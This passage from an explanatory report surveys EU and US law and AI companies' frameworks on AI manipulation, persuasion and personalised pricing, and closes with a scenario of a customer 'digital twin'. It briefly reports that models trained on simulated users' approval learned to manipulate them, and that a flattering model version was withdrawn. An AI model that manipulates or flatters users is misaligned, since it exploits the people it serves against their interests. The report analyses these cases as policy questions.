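Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans two kinds of manipulation by AI. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

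Article 5(1)(a) applies only if all of the following are true:

- **Technique.** The system uses techniques that people cannot consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- **Distortion.** The techniques materially distort someone's behaviour, or are meant to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- **A different decision.** The person therefore decides something they would not otherwise have decided.
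- **Significant harm.** The decision causes significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The technique need not be hidden or deceptive, but the system must materially distort behaviour and cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm. This ban and the one in Article 5(1)(a) apply only to uses of a model that are likely to cause such harm, so a firm can hold as detailed a model as it likes without breaking either.

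The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how it interprets these conditions, though the law firm Wiggin points out that they are not binding. The guidelines count physical, psychological and financial harm, and take into account how severe and lasting it is and how vulnerable the victims are. The ban could cover, for example, a system that tailors persuasive messages to someone's personal data and does them significant harm. Personalised advertising is not manipulative in itself.

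Under the guidelines, a system can also break the ban without anyone intending it to manipulate people, for example if it learned to do so from human feedback. "Purposefully" therefore describes the technique rather than the developer's intent. The models that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' approval learned to manipulate in much this way.

Under the guidelines, "vulnerability" has a narrower meaning. Living in extreme poverty counts as a specific economic situation, but loneliness does not, because anybody can be lonely. A system that exploited a user's loneliness could therefore break only the first ban, which has an extra condition about techniques. The same presumably applies to the weaknesses that a policy model is most able to find, such as a tendency to panic at "last one left" notices or to give in late at night.

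Article 5 would not protect even the shopper who panics at the notice and buys a coat she would not otherwise have bought, because one unwanted coat is hardly significant harm. The Act's preamble says that harm can build up over time, so a shop whose AI led her to spend her rent money every month would be more likely to break the ban. But ten shops that each sold her one coat could together do the same damage without any of them breaking it.

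### European consumer and platform law

Ordinary consumer law has a lower threshold. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a shop may not mislead people about whether a product is available, so a false "last one left" notice is illegal whether or not the shop has a model of its customers' behaviour. The directive also bans putting undue pressure on consumers. It governs how a shop uses such a model. A practice need only be likely to make people buy something they would not otherwise have bought, even if it causes no significant harm.

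Courts usually ask how a practice would affect the average consumer, which is an awkward test when a shop shows every person something different. In guidance from 2021, the Commission suggested that courts could judge a highly personalised practice from the viewpoint of the person who received it. One of its examples is a trader who learns that a teenager is upset about something in their private life and sends them emotional advertising at that moment.

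The Digital Services Act adds rules for online platforms, which publish what their users or other sellers provide. Platforms may not show children advertising based on profiling, use profiles containing sensitive data to target advertising at anyone, or design their pages to deceive or manipulate people. They must explain how they rank what they recommend. The largest, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer recommendations that do not use profiling.

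These rules govern how models of people are used, and they have limits. Rules for platforms don't cover a shop that sells only its own coats. If a user switches off profiling, the platform can no longer use a model of them to choose what to show, but it still decides what comes first, which was enough to redirect clicks in the search experiment described earlier.

The strictest rules on using personal data to persuade people apply to politics. Since October 2025, anyone who uses personal data to target online political ads in the EU must have collected the data from the person targeted and obtained their separate, explicit consent to use it for political advertising. Profiling with sensitive data is banned even with consent. Meta and Google stopped carrying political ads in the EU rather than comply. If Hackenburg and Margetts are right that general messages persuade about as well as tailored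 ones, campaigns have lost more from being unable to advertise on these platforms than from the limits on targeting.

### The planned Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Parliament and the member states must still negotiate it before it can become law. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) goes through its main provisions. Article 10 would extend the ban on deceptive and manipulative design from platforms to every trader with a website or app. The Act would let the Commission fine companies up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover for some infringements that affect much of the EU.

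Two articles concern models of individuals. Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling if a trader used sensitive data or knew "with reasonable certainty" that the person was a child. Article 13 would ban individual pricing that is likely to harm someone the trader knows to be a child or vulnerable. Traders would not have to collect more data to find out. According to the same blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment also included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not contain one.

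The condition about knowledge would be hard to apply to a policy model. A network can learn that a customer accepts high prices at the end of a bad week, even if nobody at the company has classed that customer as vulnerable. A court would then have to decide whether the company knew about the vulnerability it had acted on. A company that checked its model for such patterns would be easier to prosecute than one that didn't.

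Campaigners and industry criticise the proposal for different reasons. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), written for the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of it but argues that it still leaves too much of the work to users. *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026), written for a technology trade association, complains that it duplicates existing rules. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect people well enough when AI agents or individual prices are involved.

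### Personal prices in American law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began an inquiry into individual pricing in 2024, when its chair, Lina Khan, ordered companies that help retailers set prices to hand over information. The inquiry produced the January 2025 findings described earlier. Khan's successor, Andrew Ferguson, has stopped using the term "surveillance pricing" but still addresses the subject.

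The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (August 2026) acknowledges that Congress has not given the agency power to ban individual pricing outright, but the agency can act against unfair or deceptive practices. The statement argues that shoppers who see a price online reasonably expect everyone else to see the same one, so a shop that secretly personalises it is probably deceiving them. Under the draft, the shop should disclose that the price is personal, what it is based on and which kinds of data went into it. The argument does not apply where people already expect prices to differ, as with insurance.

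The draft policy governs how models are used, and companies can satisfy most of it by disclosing that a price is personalized. According to the draft, shoppers who know this can avoid the price, for instance by browsing privately or going to another shop. The FTC also said in its announcement that secretly collecting data for individual pricing could break the law, which would bring the policy closer to governing the model itself. Comments were due by 25 September 2026, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026).

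A shop can also use a model to raise what people pay without changing any price. Durbin (2026), in *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing*, describes a hypothetical case from the FTC's earlier findings, in which a shop classes a customer as a new parent and puts the more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of their search results. Each thermometer costs the same for everybody, so a rule that covers only prices would not apply.

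Several states have gone further than the FTC. The table is based on *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, a September 2026 survey by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026).

| State | What it covers | What it requires | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Most goods and services | A notice that an algorithm set the price using personal data | November 2025 |
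| Maryland | Food at large grocers and delivery services | No higher price for one person based on their data | October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Shops and delivery services | No individual pricing, with exceptions for discounts | July 2027 |
| Connecticut | Other businesses selling online | A notice that personal data increased the price | July 2027 |
| New Jersey | Groceries and household goods | No prices that vary with personal data, with narrower exceptions | August 2027 |

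New York's notice must read "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Shoppers can't tell from it whether they are paying more or less than other people. Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026) reports that the fine is up to $1,000 per violation and that the law survived a free-speech challenge from retailers.

Exceptions for discounts can undo a ban on higher prices. The coat shop described earlier wanted to charge its three shoppers $120, $90 and $70. It could instead set an official price of $120, then send the second shopper a $30 voucher and the third a $50 voucher. Each shopper would pay the same as before, without anyone paying more than the official price. Maryland's law would allow a grocer to do much the same with promotional offers. Connecticut would require the shop to post each discount and its terms prominently, which would make secret vouchers difficult.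 New Jersey allows only discounts with public conditions that the seller applies uniformly, so a grocer there could offer a discount to pensioners but could not create one for a single person.

New York may soon replace its notice requirement with a ban. In June 2026 the legislature passed the One Fair Price Act, which would outlaw most individual pricing and the collection or storage of personal data for that purpose. The act comes closer than any other American pricing rule here to governing whether a firm may hold a model at all. Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of 2026 to act on it, according to IBTimes UK's *New York Just Banned Shops From Charging You More* (2026).

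All these laws depend on somebody noticing a violation. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that witnesses at a Senate hearing in August stressed how hard it is for shoppers and regulators to identify individual pricing. New Jersey lets shoppers sue for triple damages, but it is unclear how a court would calculate their loss, because it would need to know what the shop would have charged without the data.

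Few American laws address manipulation by AI directly. Since January 2026, Texas has banned AI systems that developers intentionally design to encourage suicide, violence or crime. The ban would not cover a model that learned such behaviour by accident, but the AI Act would, as the Commission reads it.

### AI companies' own rules

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists the model abilities that would call for extra precautions. In September 2025 the company added "harmful manipulation". A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this would be reasonably likely to cause severe harm on a large scale. Google would then have to show that it had reduced the risk enough before releasing the model widely. The DeepMind experiments described earlier are part of the company's effort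 to measure such abilities.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks and weapons. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. Under the new version, the company tracks an ability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and said it would manage the risk through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

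There is a reasonable case for the decision, since covert persuasion had little effect in the eight-week experiment described earlier. But the criteria fit this kind of risk poorly, because an assistant that influenced its users would probably do so gradually. Ten days after publishing the framework, OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o that it soon had to withdraw.

OpenAI still has to assess manipulation if it follows the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which it signed in 2025. The code is voluntary, but it is the simplest way for developers of the most powerful models to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that these developers must always assess, and mentions "personalised targeting" of large populations or of high-stakes decision-makers, which would include the finance minister in the earlier example. Google,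 Anthropic and Microsoft also signed, but Meta refused.

None of these frameworks stops a company from holding detailed models of its users. They cover harm that a general-purpose model could do to a society or its leaders, and harm to an individual, such as buying too many coats, falls far below their thresholds.

Product policies matter more to an individual. ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations, and users can switch this off or delete what it has stored. When OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, it said advertisers would not see conversations and advertisements would not affect answers. But it used the current conversation, and past ones if the user allowed it, to choose which advertisement to show. Since December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its assistant to personalise advertisements in most countries, leaving out sensitive subjects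 such as health and politics. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would carry no advertising.

Keeping conversations from advertisers protects users' privacy, but it does not reduce OpenAI's own power to steer users. An advertiser doesn't need to see a user's twin if the platform will use it on the advertiser's behalf.

Some companies also restrict what their models will do for business customers. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, bars businesses from using the model to manipulate users against their interests, for example through false urgency. But a company can change such a policy at any time, and outsiders can seldom check whether the model follows it.

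### Firms as fiduciaries

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argues for a more general duty in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). He proposes that online companies should owe the people who depend on them duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty, much as a *fiduciary* does. A fiduciary must act in another person's interests because that person has to trust them. For example, patients tell doctors things they would tell nobody else and can't easily judge the advice they get, so the law forbids doctors to exploit them. Balkin argues that people depend on online companies in a similar way.

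In the United States, free speech protections can prevent states from restricting how companies use personal data. Drug companies bought records of what each doctor prescribed, and their sales staff used them to tailor their pitches. Vermont restricted the practice, but in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down the law as a violation of free speech. Balkin argues that the law has long limited what professionals may do with their clients' information, so it could do the same for companies in a similar position of trust.

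A duty of loyalty would govern how companies use what they know about people. It could cover manipulation even when no harm can be proved, because a fiduciary breaks the duty by putting its own interests first. Balkin wanted to stop companies from winning people's trust and then betraying it, but he did not mean to ban targeted advertising.

Lina Khan, who later led the FTC, and David Pozen criticised the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They pointed out that the directors of most large American technology companies already owe a fiduciary duty to shareholders, who gain when users spend more time and money. A doctor's income doesn't normally depend on keeping patients ill, but a platform funded by advertising earns more when it learns more about its users and holds their attention for longer. Khan and Pozen argued that the duty would achieve little if it left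 this business alone, and that if it didn't, a direct ban on the business would be clearer. They also feared that the proposal would make dominant companies look respectable and distract legislators from breaking them up.

Balkin replied in 2020 that directors must obey the law even when it costs shareholders money, so a statute could put users first. He added that a government can use competition law as well. His reply answers the legal objection better than the economic one. A company that profits from disloyalty will look for ways to be disloyal that nobody can prove, and smaller acts of steering are harder to prove. The proposal therefore seems better suited to a personal AI agent that its user pays for than to a social network funded by advertising. In 2018 a group of senators introduced the Data Care Act, a bill based on the idea, but Congress has not passed it.

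### A twin that times offers

Suppose an online clothing company has an accurate digital twin of a customer, Ana. She agreed to an interview and let the company combine her answers with her purchase history to recommend clothes. The twin predicts a 10% chance that she will buy a certain jacket if the offer arrives at noon on a weekday, and a 40% chance if it arrives late on a Sunday night, so the company sends it late on Sunday night. The company describes the jacket truthfully and charges everyone the same price.

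In the EU, Ana's consent makes it legal to hold the twin, but only for the purposes she agreed to. Choosing the moment she is most likely to give in is arguably a different purpose from recommending clothes, so the company may need to ask for her consent again. She can withdraw her consent at any time, and if she objects to profiling for marketing, the company has to stop. But if all she sees is an offer for a jacket, she has no reason to object.

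The AI Act does not forbid the Sunday offer, because buying one jacket does her no significant harm. Consumer law might forbid it, depending on why she buys on Sundays. The offer is ordinary marketing if that is when she has time to shop. But if the company knows that she buys when she is exhausted and dreading Monday, the offer resembles the Commission's example of the upset teenager. The Digital Services Act's rules on design and advertising do not apply if the company sells only its own clothes.

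In the United States, the pricing laws don't cover an offer at the normal price, but the FTC might act if the company had promised to use Ana's data only for recommendations.

| What the company does | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a true offer at the normal price when she is most likely to buy | Legal if her consent covers it, unless it exploits her distress | Legal |
| Adds a false "last one left" | Illegal | Illegal |
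| Charges her more than other people | Legal if the company tells her the price is personal | Notice required in New York; banned for shops in Connecticut from July 2027 |
| Gives her a private discount on Sunday nights | Legal if the company tells her the price is personal | Notice required in New York; in Connecticut the shop must post the terms |
| Times offers to a shopping compulsion until she is deep in debt | Probably banned by the AI Act | Possibly an unfair practice |

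The twin makes little difference in the second row, since the lie is illegal whoever it is told to. The twin matters most in the first row, where the law is most permissive. A duty of loyalty would require the company in that row to ask whether the timing served Ana or only its sales. It might then offer her the jacket at noon, or let her choose when to hear from it.

Whichever rule applied, a regulator would have to show that the timing changed what Ana did, which is normally very hard to prove for one person. Here the company has already used its twin to estimate that sending the offer on Sunday night raised the chance of a sale by 30 percentage points, and a regulator who obtained the twin could run the comparison again. The company would therefore have good reason to delete the twin as soon as it had sent the offer. Until an investigation began, it could defend the deletion by saying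 that, under European law, firms must not keep personal data longer than they need it.
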